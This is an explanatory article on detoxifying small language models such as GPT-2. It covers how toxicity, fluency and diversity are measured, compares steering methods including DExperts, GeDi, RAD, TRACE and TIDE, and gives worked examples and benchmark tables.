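# Toxicity reduction versus fluency and diversity in small language models

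## How toxicity, fluency and diversity are measured

A language model trained on web text will sometimes write insults, slurs and threats, because web text contains them. Detoxification is any change to the model, or to how text is generated from it, that is meant to make the output less toxic. Since 2020 researchers have tried many methods, mostly on GPT-2, a family of fairly small OpenAI models. These methods usually reduce toxicity, but their side effects are harder to determine. The remaining text may read worse or vary less, and the model may become worse at handling the speech of particular groups. Most published estimates of these side effects rely on a few automatic measures, each of which misses some problems.

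### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text it adds to a given opening, or prompt, is called a continuation. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different continuations.

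Drawing from the full distribution gives poor text because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability, together come up often enough to spoil a passage. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws only from that set. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $p$ is 0.9. The first three stay, since they sum to 0.95, and their new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The set is larger when the model's probabilities are spread over more tokens. The main detoxification studies use $p = 0.9$ and stop after at most 20 tokens.

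Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). It comes in four sizes, usually labelled Small (124 million parameters), Medium (355 million), Large (774 million) and XL (about 1.5 billion). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released the three smaller models in stages between February and August 2019 and the largest that November.

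Open weights made GPT-2 convenient for this work, since many detoxification methods retrain the model or alter its internal computations. Even methods that adjust only the output probabilities are harder to apply to a closed model. When *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied its method to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's interface provided only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Computing time mattered too. A standard evaluation takes 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, or 250,000 per method. On the hardware used in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), plain GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds per continuation, while PPLM, a steering method that recomputes the model's internal state during generation, took 14 seconds. At those speeds, a full evaluation takes 14 hours with plain GPT-2 and 40 days with PPLM.

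Gehman and colleagues found that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced toxic text about as readily as GPT-2 Small, so GPT-2's small size did not make its toxicity before detoxification unusual. That comparison does not show whether detoxification has the same side effects in larger models.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective score

Nearly all of these studies use prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues built from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit that imitates GPT-2's training data. They split the text into sentences, scored each one with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, and drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score bands between 0 and 1. They then split each sentence in half by word count, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as the original human continuation. After filtering, the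 copy that TensorFlow distributes has 99,442 prompts, averaging about 12 tokens.

The equal bands make toxic sentences far more common than they are on the web. Half of the sampled sentences score 0.5 or more, against 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText. This was deliberate, because a random sample would contain little toxic text. A prompt is the first half of a sentence and counts as non-toxic if it scores below 0.5. About 50,000 of the full sentences are toxic, but only 21,744 of the prompts are, so at least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts, more than a third, come from toxic sentences. Results on non-toxic prompts are therefore closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often GPT-2 produces toxic text in ordinary use.

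The Perspective score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant as a probability, so 0.8 should mean that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier learns to predict human toxicity ratings, such as those that crowd-workers gave to some 160,000 Wikipedia comments published by Perspective API.

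A Perspective toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A stock insult that every reader finds rude can score 0.95, while a veiled threat that half of them miss scores 0.5. Perspective has a separate attribute for severe toxicity, but the standard benchmarks do not use it. So when a model's average score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its output has become less likely to strike readers as toxic, but the toxic text that remains is not necessarily milder.

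Whether a toxicity score can be read as a probability is also disputed. Gehman and colleagues read it that way because Google had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that half the comments used for calibration were toxic, a mix that no real body of text resembles. If 3% of a model's continuations are truly toxic and they otherwise resemble the calibration comments, then by Bayes' rule a continuation that scores 0.9 has about a 22% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has a 3% probability. Scores can still be used to rank two models on the same prompts, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 is a convention.

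Perspective also agrees with people less on model outputs than on human-written text. Three members of Gehman's team judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Their judgements matched Perspective's 88% of the time on the documents and 80% on the outputs, and the correlation was 0.83 on the documents and 0.65 on the outputs. Perspective is also biased against some dialects, and Google retrained it without notice before its closure at the end of 2026. These two weaknesses affect particular comparisons.

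### What "at least once in 25" hides

Gehman and colleagues introduced the two toxicity measures that later papers adopted. Write $s_{ij}$ for the Perspective score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and 25 continuations each. Expected maximum toxicity averages the worst score per prompt:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose worst continuation reaches 0.5:

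$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

In a small example, a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The first prompt's continuations have toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.62, and the second's have scores of 0.12, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.20. Expected maximum toxicity is 0.46, the average of the two maxima, 0.62 and 0.30. Only the continuation scoring 0.62 counts as toxic, so one prompt in two has a toxic continuation and toxicity probability is 0.5, although only one continuation in eight is toxic and the average score is 0.19.

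These are the starting points against which later methods measure their gains:

| Base model | Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | none | 0.44 | 0.33 | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | non-toxic | 0.51 | 0.48 | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | toxic | 0.75 | 0.88 | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | 10,000 non-toxic | 0.527 | 0.520 | Liu and colleagues |

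A toxicity probability of 0.52 is easy to misread as "half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic". If every prompt carried the same chance $q$ of a toxic continuation, the chance of at least one in 25 would be

$$\text{TP} = 1 - (1-q)^{25}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - (1-\text{TP})^{1/25}.$$

A toxicity probability of 0.52 then corresponds to about 2.9% of single continuations. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, report 0.035 for a GPT-2 Large that they trained against the Perspective score, or about 0.14% of single continuations (both conversions are this reference's own arithmetic). The fall of 48.5 percentage points on the benchmark's scale is therefore a fall of less than three points per continuation. The relative fall looks larger after the conversion, at about twentyfold instead of fifteenfold.

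Prompts differ in how often they yield toxic text, which raises the true rate. Suppose that a quarter of the prompts yield toxic text 20% of the time and the rest 1.8% of the time. The toxicity probability is again 0.52, but now 6.3% of all continuations are toxic. Once a prompt has produced one toxic continuation, further ones don't raise the toxicity probability, so 2.9% is the lowest average rate compatible with 0.52. The real prompts are certainly uneven. Gehman and colleagues found 327 that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 from every model they tried, including detoxified ones. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some innocuous ones ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

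The score also rises with the number of continuations sampled per prompt. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, a model that scores 0.48 over 25 continuations would score only 0.23 over ten. Gehman and colleagues sampled just ten per prompt from PPLM because it was so slow, so part of its apparent advantage over GPT-2 in their results may come from having fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

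### Output perplexity and the reward for dullness

The usual stand-in for fluency is output perplexity. A larger model, typically GPT-2 XL, reads a finished continuation $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and assigns a probability to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P_{\text{XL}}(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_{<t})\right)$$

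If the larger model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64, the product is 1/4096 and the perplexity is 8, the same as if each token had a probability of 1/8. Liu and colleagues report the mean perplexity over all continuations, which is 25.45 for GPT-2 Large. This mean is sensitive to outliers. If nine continuations have a perplexity of 20 and one garbled continuation has a perplexity of 500, the mean is 68.

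Papers on detoxification treat lower as better. That holds for garbled text, but below a certain point it fails, as these results from Holtzman and colleagues show. They generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and let the same model score them:

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
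| Beam search (looks for a highly probable sequence) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Repetitive text has by far the best (lowest) perplexity, but it is the worst to read. Once a phrase has occurred, the model gives it a higher probability of occurring again, and each repetition raises that probability further. For example, if the first five tokens of a 20-token continuation each have probability 1/32 and the other fifteen, which repeat them, each have probability 1/2, the perplexity is 4. If all twenty tokens were new and had probability 1/32, it would be 32. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found in *Mirostat* that, across sampling settings, the logarithm of perplexity falls almost linearly as repetition rises.

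Repetitive loops have less room to develop in 20 tokens than in 200, but a detoxified model can also get a better perplexity score by using stock phrases, which are easy to predict. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which is a more sensible target than the lowest possible score.

### Fixed-text perplexity

Fixed-text perplexity uses the same formula, but the detoxified model scores text written by people. Suppose the base model gives the words of "That was damn good" the probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/64 and 1/4, for a perplexity of 8. If detoxification changes only the probability of "damn", cutting it to 1/1024, the perplexity doubles to 16.

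On a test set of web text, Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 18.04 for GPT-2 Small and 18.57 after further training on non-toxic documents. They concluded that their methods had not weakened the model, which seems right for web text as a whole. But an average over general text barely reflects changes in small parts of it. If perplexity doubled on 1% of the tokens and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise only from 18.04 to about 18.17.

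Output perplexity and fixed-text perplexity can move in opposite directions because they average over different texts. Output perplexity covers only what the model still writes, so a kind of sentence that has vanished from its output cannot count against it. Fixed-text perplexity covers what people write, including whatever the model has stopped expecting. A toy case with a single word makes the split visible. People choose one common word 60% of the time and each of eight rarer words 5% of the time, and both the base model and the larger scoring model have learned this exactly. Both perplexities are then 4.5. Now detoxification pushes the common word to 92% and each rare word to 1%:

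- Output perplexity drops to 2.0, an apparent gain in fluency.
- Fixed-text perplexity rises to 6.6, because people still use the rare words 40% of the time.

Output perplexity can also rise sharply when fixed-text perplexity rises only slightly. If a steering method shifts 5% of the probability at every step to unsuitable tokens, fixed-text perplexity rises by only about 5%. But unless truncation removes those tokens, 64% of 20-token continuations will contain at least one.

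### Dist-n

For diversity the standard measure is Dist-n, from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). It counts distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) and divides by the length of the text. Detoxification papers pool the 25 continuations of a prompt and then average over prompts:

$$\text{Dist-}n = \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

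The continuations "he went home early" and "he went home late" have eight words in total, five of them distinct, so Dist-1 is 0.63. They have four distinct pairs and three distinct triples of consecutive words. Dividing each count by the eight words gives a Dist-2 of 0.50 and a Dist-3 of 0.38.

A continuation of 20 words contains only 18 triples, so Dist-3 cannot exceed 0.90 at that length. GPT-2 Large scores 0.85 in the results of Liu and colleagues, which is close to the ceiling, so almost every triple is unique. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that Dist-n penalises longer texts because common words recur as a text grows. They proposed dividing by the number of distinct tokens expected at that length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) divides by the number of n-grams instead of the number of words, which would raise the Dist-2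 of the example from 0.50 to 0.67.

Dist-n does not measure meaning, whichever denominator is used. Twenty-five paraphrases of one polite remark can score as well as 25 different thoughts, and random words score highest. Dist-n is also computed separately for each prompt, so it does not penalize a model for answering all 10,000 prompts with the same 25 varied sentences.

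## Benchmark results for steering word choice during generation

Decoding-time steering changes the probabilities of the next word during generation without changing the model's weights. It is hard to know which words to make less likely, and when. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero, but this lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Small on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. Giving each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty, learned from toxic and non-toxic documents, lowered it to 0.39. Both methods treat a word the same way in every sentence. Later methods use context and differ mainly in where they get their information about toxicity.

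### Further training on non-toxic text

The baseline in most of these comparisons is domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which doesn't steer generation but continues GPT-2's original next-token training on clean documents only. Liu and colleagues scored OpenWebText with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2% of documents (about 150,000, or 63 million tokens) and trained GPT-2 Large on them. Generation then works as before and needs no extra computation.

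DAPT reduces toxicity but leaves a lot of it. Gehman and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-2 Small's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. A likely reason for the remaining toxicity is that clean documents contain few passages that invite an insult, so the model is trained on few examples of continuing such passages without one. The training data also doesn't mark what to avoid.

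### PPLM and GeDi

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced PPLM, which starts from Bayes' rule. For a text $x$ and a wanted attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

The language model supplies $p(x)$ and a separate, small classifier supplies $p(a \mid x)$, so the same GPT-2 can work with many classifiers. At each token, PPLM does the following:

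1. GPT-2 reads the text so far and computes its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that its layers pass forward.
2. The classifier estimates from these vectors how likely the text is to have the attribute.
3. The program computes the gradient of that estimate, which is the direction in which a small change to the vectors would raise it fastest, and moves the vectors a step that way. Liu and colleagues used ten such steps per token.
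4. GPT-2 recomputes the next-word probabilities from the altered vectors, and the program draws a word.

Published results for PPLM conflict. Gehman and colleagues found it among the best methods on GPT-2 Small, with a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect on GPT-2 Large, where the probability was 0.518 with PPLM and 0.520 without it. Part of the gap comes from the ten continuations per prompt that Gehman and colleagues drew. A rate of 0.17 over ten continuations corresponds to at most 0.37 over 25, which is still below the 0.48 for GPT-2 Small without PPLM. The rest of the gap could come from tuning. Liu and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for the larger model, and they chose the step size and number of steps on only twenty prompts because each continuation took 25 seconds.

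GeDi avoids the gradients. It uses a second language model, based on GPT-2 Medium, that has learned to write in either of two modes, toxic or non-toxic, depending on a code at the start of the text. For each candidate next token, the program compares how probable the text would be in each mode. If the modes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{non-toxic} \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(x_{\le t} \mid \text{non-toxic})}{P(x_{\le t} \mid \text{non-toxic}) + P(x_{\le t} \mid \text{toxic})}.$$

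GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with one pass in its toxic mode and one in its non-toxic mode, which makes it much faster than PPLM. It then multiplies each token's base probability by the estimated probability that the text is non-toxic with that token, raised to a power. With the recommended power for detoxification, 30, a token with an estimate of 0.99 ends up about 17 times as likely as one with an estimate of 0.90, if their base probabilities are equal.

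*GeDi* (2020) reports that its method makes GPT-2 much less toxic "without sacrificing linguistic quality". Liu and colleagues also found that GeDi reduced toxicity, but output perplexity rose from 25.45 to 60.03. Some of that rise may come from GeDi's default settings, which penalize repeated words, since repetition lowers perplexity and the other methods have no such penalty.

### How DExperts combines three models

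DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds two language models to the base model. Both begin as copies of GPT-2. Training on toxic comments turns one into the "anti-expert", and training on non-toxic comments turns the other into the "expert". At each step all three models read the same text and compute logits, which are $z$ for the base model, $z^+$ for the expert and $z^-$ for the anti-expert. The program draws the next token from

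$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering and $\alpha = 0$ gives back the base model. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, so adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$\tilde P(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A token's weight rises if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and falls if the expert gives it a lower one. Tokens that are equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments keep their base weight.

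The ratio is unreliable for very rare tokens. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million under the base model and the expert, and one in a billion under the anti-expert. With $\alpha = 2$, its weight is $10^{-6} \times 1000^2 = 1$, enough to outrank every sensible word. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict the vocabulary to the base model's nucleus ($p = 0.9$) before adding the experts. Steering can then only reorder words that were already plausible, so it cannot help when every word in the nucleus leads to something toxic.

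The training data come from Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites that Google's Jigsaw unit released for a public competition. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators labelled it toxic and as non-toxic if none did, and dropped the rest. That left about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They set $\alpha$ to 2.0 after looking at how toxicity and fluency traded off.

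An invented example shows how the formula affects individual words. Suppose the prompt is "My new neighbour is a" and the nucleus contains three words, including the insult "moron" and the harmless word "woman". Suppose also that toxic comments mention women more often than non-toxic ones do, so the anti-expert gives "woman" extra probability.

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
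|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% | 77% | 91% | 98.8% |
| woman | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 30% | 17% | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| moron | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 20% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.03% |

At $\alpha = 2$ the weights are $0.50 \times 2^2 = 2.00$ for "teacher", $0.30 \times 0.75^2 = 0.17$ for "woman" and $0.20 \times 0.33^2 = 0.02$ for "moron". Dividing each weight by their sum gives the percentages. The insult becomes 20 times rarer, as intended, but "woman" also becomes four times rarer, even though the expert and the base model give it the same probability. In a set of 25 continuations, seven or eight would start with "woman" without steering, and about two would at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 4$, three sets in four would have no continuation starting with it.

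Sometimes this side effect is wanted. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his". The word "her" is harmless by itself, but here it could lead to a description of an assault. The formula treats wanted and unwanted cases alike because it contains only the ratio.

Steering word choice can change a text's subject as well as its tone. In one test prompt, a woman makes out with a man, takes pictures with him in a photo booth and watches him. Plain GPT-2 continued with sex in a bathroom. With DExperts at $\alpha = 2$, the continuation had the man "play drums on the rooftop patio with his band".

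### The DExperts benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 continuations per prompt, except for PPLM, which they ran on only 1,000 prompts. Later papers have copied many of these results.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.45 |
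| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32.58 |
| Expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.41 |

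By these measures, DExperts with large experts is clearly better than the alternatives. Its perplexity is about the same as DAPT's, but only 12.8% of prompts still lead to a toxic continuation, compared with 36.0% for DAPT. If all prompts were equally risky, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 2.9% for the base model to about 0.5%. Perplexity is 27% higher than the base model's, and Dist-3 hardly changes. Neither perplexity nor Dist-3 would show the loss of a word like "woman" in the example.

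The expert performs poorly on its own. Although it was fine-tuned on 1.4 million non-toxic comments, it still produces toxic text for 46.4% of prompts, and its perplexity is high because its output resembles online comments whatever the prompt. So the gain comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models. Small experts, based on GPT-2 Small, lower toxicity slightly more than large ones but have higher perplexity. On one graphics card, a continuation took 0.094 seconds with plain GPT-2 Large, 0.186 with small experts and 0.334 with large ones.

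The experts can differ from the base model. The same large experts cut the toxicity probability for Ada, a version of GPT-3, from 0.515 to 0.111.

### Steering with an anti-expert alone

The anti-expert-only version reuses the base model as the expert, so a token's weight becomes $P(v)\,(P(v)/P^-(v))^{\alpha}$. This version doesn't require non-toxic comments, and it achieves more than four-fifths of the full method's reduction in both toxicity measures. But perplexity doubles to 52.02, and Dist-3 falls from 0.85 to 0.73, by far the largest loss of diversity in the table.

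Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert is more toxic than GPT-2, and its text also reads more like comments on news stories. Suppose a phrase such as "I think" is five times as common in comments as in web text, whether or not the comment is toxic. In the full method, the factor of five appears in both $P^+$ and $P^-$ and cancels. With the anti-expert alone and $\alpha = 2$, it doesn't cancel, so the phrase becomes 25 times less likely relative to other words. The steering then pushes the text away from ordinary conversational English as well as from abuse. The expert's main contribution is therefore to cancel the features of toxic comments that are unrelated to toxicity.

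A later method suggests that an anti-expert can do without this partner. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, trained a toxic model by adding 100 adjustable vectors in front of the input of an otherwise frozen GPT-2 Large. They subtract probabilities instead of logits:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \alpha\,(P - P_{\text{toxic}}), \qquad \alpha = 5,$$

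then set negative values to zero and rescale. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts they report a toxicity probability of 0.115, a perplexity of 27.54 and a Dist-3 of 0.86. The perplexity may look better than it is, because they computed it over the whole set of outputs and compared it with the older average per continuation.

With the subtraction, no word's weight can grow more than sixfold before rescaling, which may be why strange words appear less often. However, any word that the toxic model makes at least 1.2 times as likely as the base model does gets a probability of exactly zero. In the three-word example, with the same toxic probabilities, "woman" and "moron" would both get zero, leaving only "teacher".

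DExperts needs little training data. Liu and colleagues trained an expert and an anti-expert on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic set. Three minutes of training on one graphics card cut expected maximum toxicity on 1,000 prompts from 0.527 to about 0.36, roughly GeDi's level. Larger training sets improved the result further. GPT-2 has already learned from the web how toxic text reads, so training only has to bring out that ability. A site could use a few hundred examples to train an anti-expert on its own idea of unacceptable language, though this would also suppress other words that happen to be common in so small a sample.

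### Scoring each candidate with a reward model

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) replaces the two extra language models with one model that scores text. Deng and Raffel swapped GPT-2 Small's output layer for one that produces a single number, then trained the model on two million comments from the same Jigsaw data to predict a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less toxic text. The model is trained to predict the full comment's score from every partial version of it, so it learns to estimate how toxic an unfinished text is likely to become.

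At each step of reward-augmented decoding (RAD), the program takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, attaches each in turn to the text so far, and obtains a reward $\rho$ for each result. It then draws from

$$\text{softmax}(z + \beta\rho),$$

which multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$. If one candidate earns 0.95 and another 0.90, a $\beta$ of 10 makes the first 1.6 times as likely as before relative to the second, and a $\beta$ of 100 makes it 148 times as likely. The reward model stores its work on the earlier text and processes only the new token for each candidate. By the estimate of Deng and Raffel, RAD with $k = 20$ multiplies the computation for GPT-2 Large by 3.4, but adds only 3% for a model with 65 billion parameters.

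Deng and Raffel claim that RAD has a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency than every other steering method, and that it matches PPO and Quark, which train the model itself against a toxicity score. They tested it on Liu and colleagues' 10,000 non-toxic prompts. With $k = 20$ and $\beta = 100$, RAD reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.384 to 0.148 and toxicity probability from 0.257 to 0.005. The base model's scores are lower than in 2021 because Perspective had changed since then and Deng and Raffel rescored the steering methods. On the new scores, DExperts had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.201, still higher than RAD's.

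The claim about fluency is weaker. Deng and Raffel give a perplexity of 13.70 for RAD and 32.41 for DExperts, but the second number comes from the 2021 table, where the base model had 25.45, compared with 11.31 in their own results. Relative to the base model in the same study, RAD raises perplexity by 21% and DExperts by 27%, a small difference. The comparison also depends on $k$, because a small $k$ excludes unusual words, which by itself lowers perplexity. With $k = 50$ and the same $\beta$, RAD's perplexity is 18.97, 68% above the base model's, while Dist-2 rises from 0.81 to 0.84, close to the base model's 0.85.

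### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

A harmless word can lead to a toxic sentence, so ideal steering would weight each candidate word by the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic, averaged over everything GPT-2 might write next. This average is infeasible to compute exactly because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows over $10^{23}$ continuations of just five tokens. GeDi and RAD therefore use a trained model to estimate the outcome.

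Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, compute the average exactly, but for a simpler model that imitates GPT-2. This is a hidden Markov model, in which the text moves through a series of unseen states. Each state has fixed probabilities for the word it produces and for the state that follows. Weng and colleagues trained it on text generated by GPT-2 Large. They also simplified the toxicity classifier: every token $x$ has a fixed weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text is non-toxic is the product of its tokens' weights. If $\bar w(z)$ is the average weight of the words that state $z$ produces, the expected product over the next $m$ tokens follows from a short recursion:

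$$V_m(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\,\bar w(z')\,V_{m-1}(z'), \qquad V_0 = 1.$$

In an example with two states, "calm" has an average weight of 1 and "heated" has 0.8. A calm text stays calm with probability 0.9, and a heated one stays heated with probability 0.7. One token ahead, the expected value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$ from the calm state and 0.86 from the heated one. Two tokens ahead, the values are 0.95 and 0.78. A word that moves the text into the heated state therefore loses about 18% of its weight relative to one that keeps it calm, even if both words are inoffensive. The program computes these values once, before generation starts, and reuses them for every prompt.

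A hidden Markov model makes poor use of the preceding text. It makes almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one". *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called LTLA ("learning to look ahead"). LTLA adds one trained layer that converts the hidden state GPT-2 has already computed for the text so far into probabilities for the Markov model's states, typically 4,096. The recursion then works as before. The whole procedure adds 14% to generation time.

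Both papers used GPT-2 Large on the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, with the 10,000-prompt setup of Liu and colleagues:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

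Yidou-Weng and colleagues claim that LTLA improves detoxification while keeping fluency and diversity close to the base model's, and the table supports this, with perplexity up by 17%. Their introduction describes the drop from 0.254 to 0.015 as one in average toxicity, but their full results show that it is in toxicity probability. In a test with continuations of 1,000 tokens, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156 and perplexity did not rise. They also measured entropy, which captures how unpredictable a model's continuations are, and found 52.5 for TRACE against 52.1 for the base model, so the steering had not narrowed the output to a few safe phrases.

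Better look-ahead reduces toxicity only slightly. LTLA's expected maximum toxicity is 0.011 lower than that of the stronger TRACE setting, although LTLA's Markov model predicts GPT-2's continuations considerably better. This may be because the classifier is now the limiting factor, since it gives "kill" the same weight in "kill the lights" as in a threat.

The lead over older methods is also smaller than these papers suggest. Both list DExperts at its 2021 score, 0.314, next to a current score for the base model. As a result, DAPT, at 0.428, appears to make GPT-2 more toxic. Deng and Raffel measured 0.201 for DExperts, using a base model that scored 0.384, almost the same as in these papers. Against that figure, LTLA's 0.152 leads by 0.05 instead of 0.16.

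### Shifting the prompt instead of the output

TIDE, from Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leaves the next-word probabilities to GPT-2 and changes the input. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding. TIDE moves these vectors slightly until the continuation is no longer toxic. It cannot compute a gradient, because Perspective returns only a score, so it estimates one by trial and error. Write $X$ for the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity score of the continuation they produce. The program adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings eight times, generates and scores a continuation each time, and computes

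$$g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. It then moves $X$ a fixed distance in the direction of $-g$. If the current continuation scores 0.8, a noisy copy that scores 0.3 pulls the embeddings towards its own noise, and one that scores 0.9 pushes them away. The program repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, which takes about three rounds on average for GPT-2 Large. The shifts are so small that the nearest token to each vector is still the original one, so the prompt reads the same when converted back to text.

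Saglam and Kalogerias claim that their method achieves the best trade-off between toxicity and fluency in most settings, but their test differs greatly from the one Liu and colleagues used. They took the 1,199 prompts that RealToxicityPrompts marks as "challenging", on which unmodified models reliably produce toxic text. In the main test, they drew three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so at 0.1 the most probable word is nearly always chosen. They ran a second test with the usual 25 continuations at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

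| Method | Temperature | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| TIDE | 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 7.66 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 1 | 0.401 | 0.337 | 11.30 |
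| TIDE | 1 | 0.324 | 0.000 | 13.98 |

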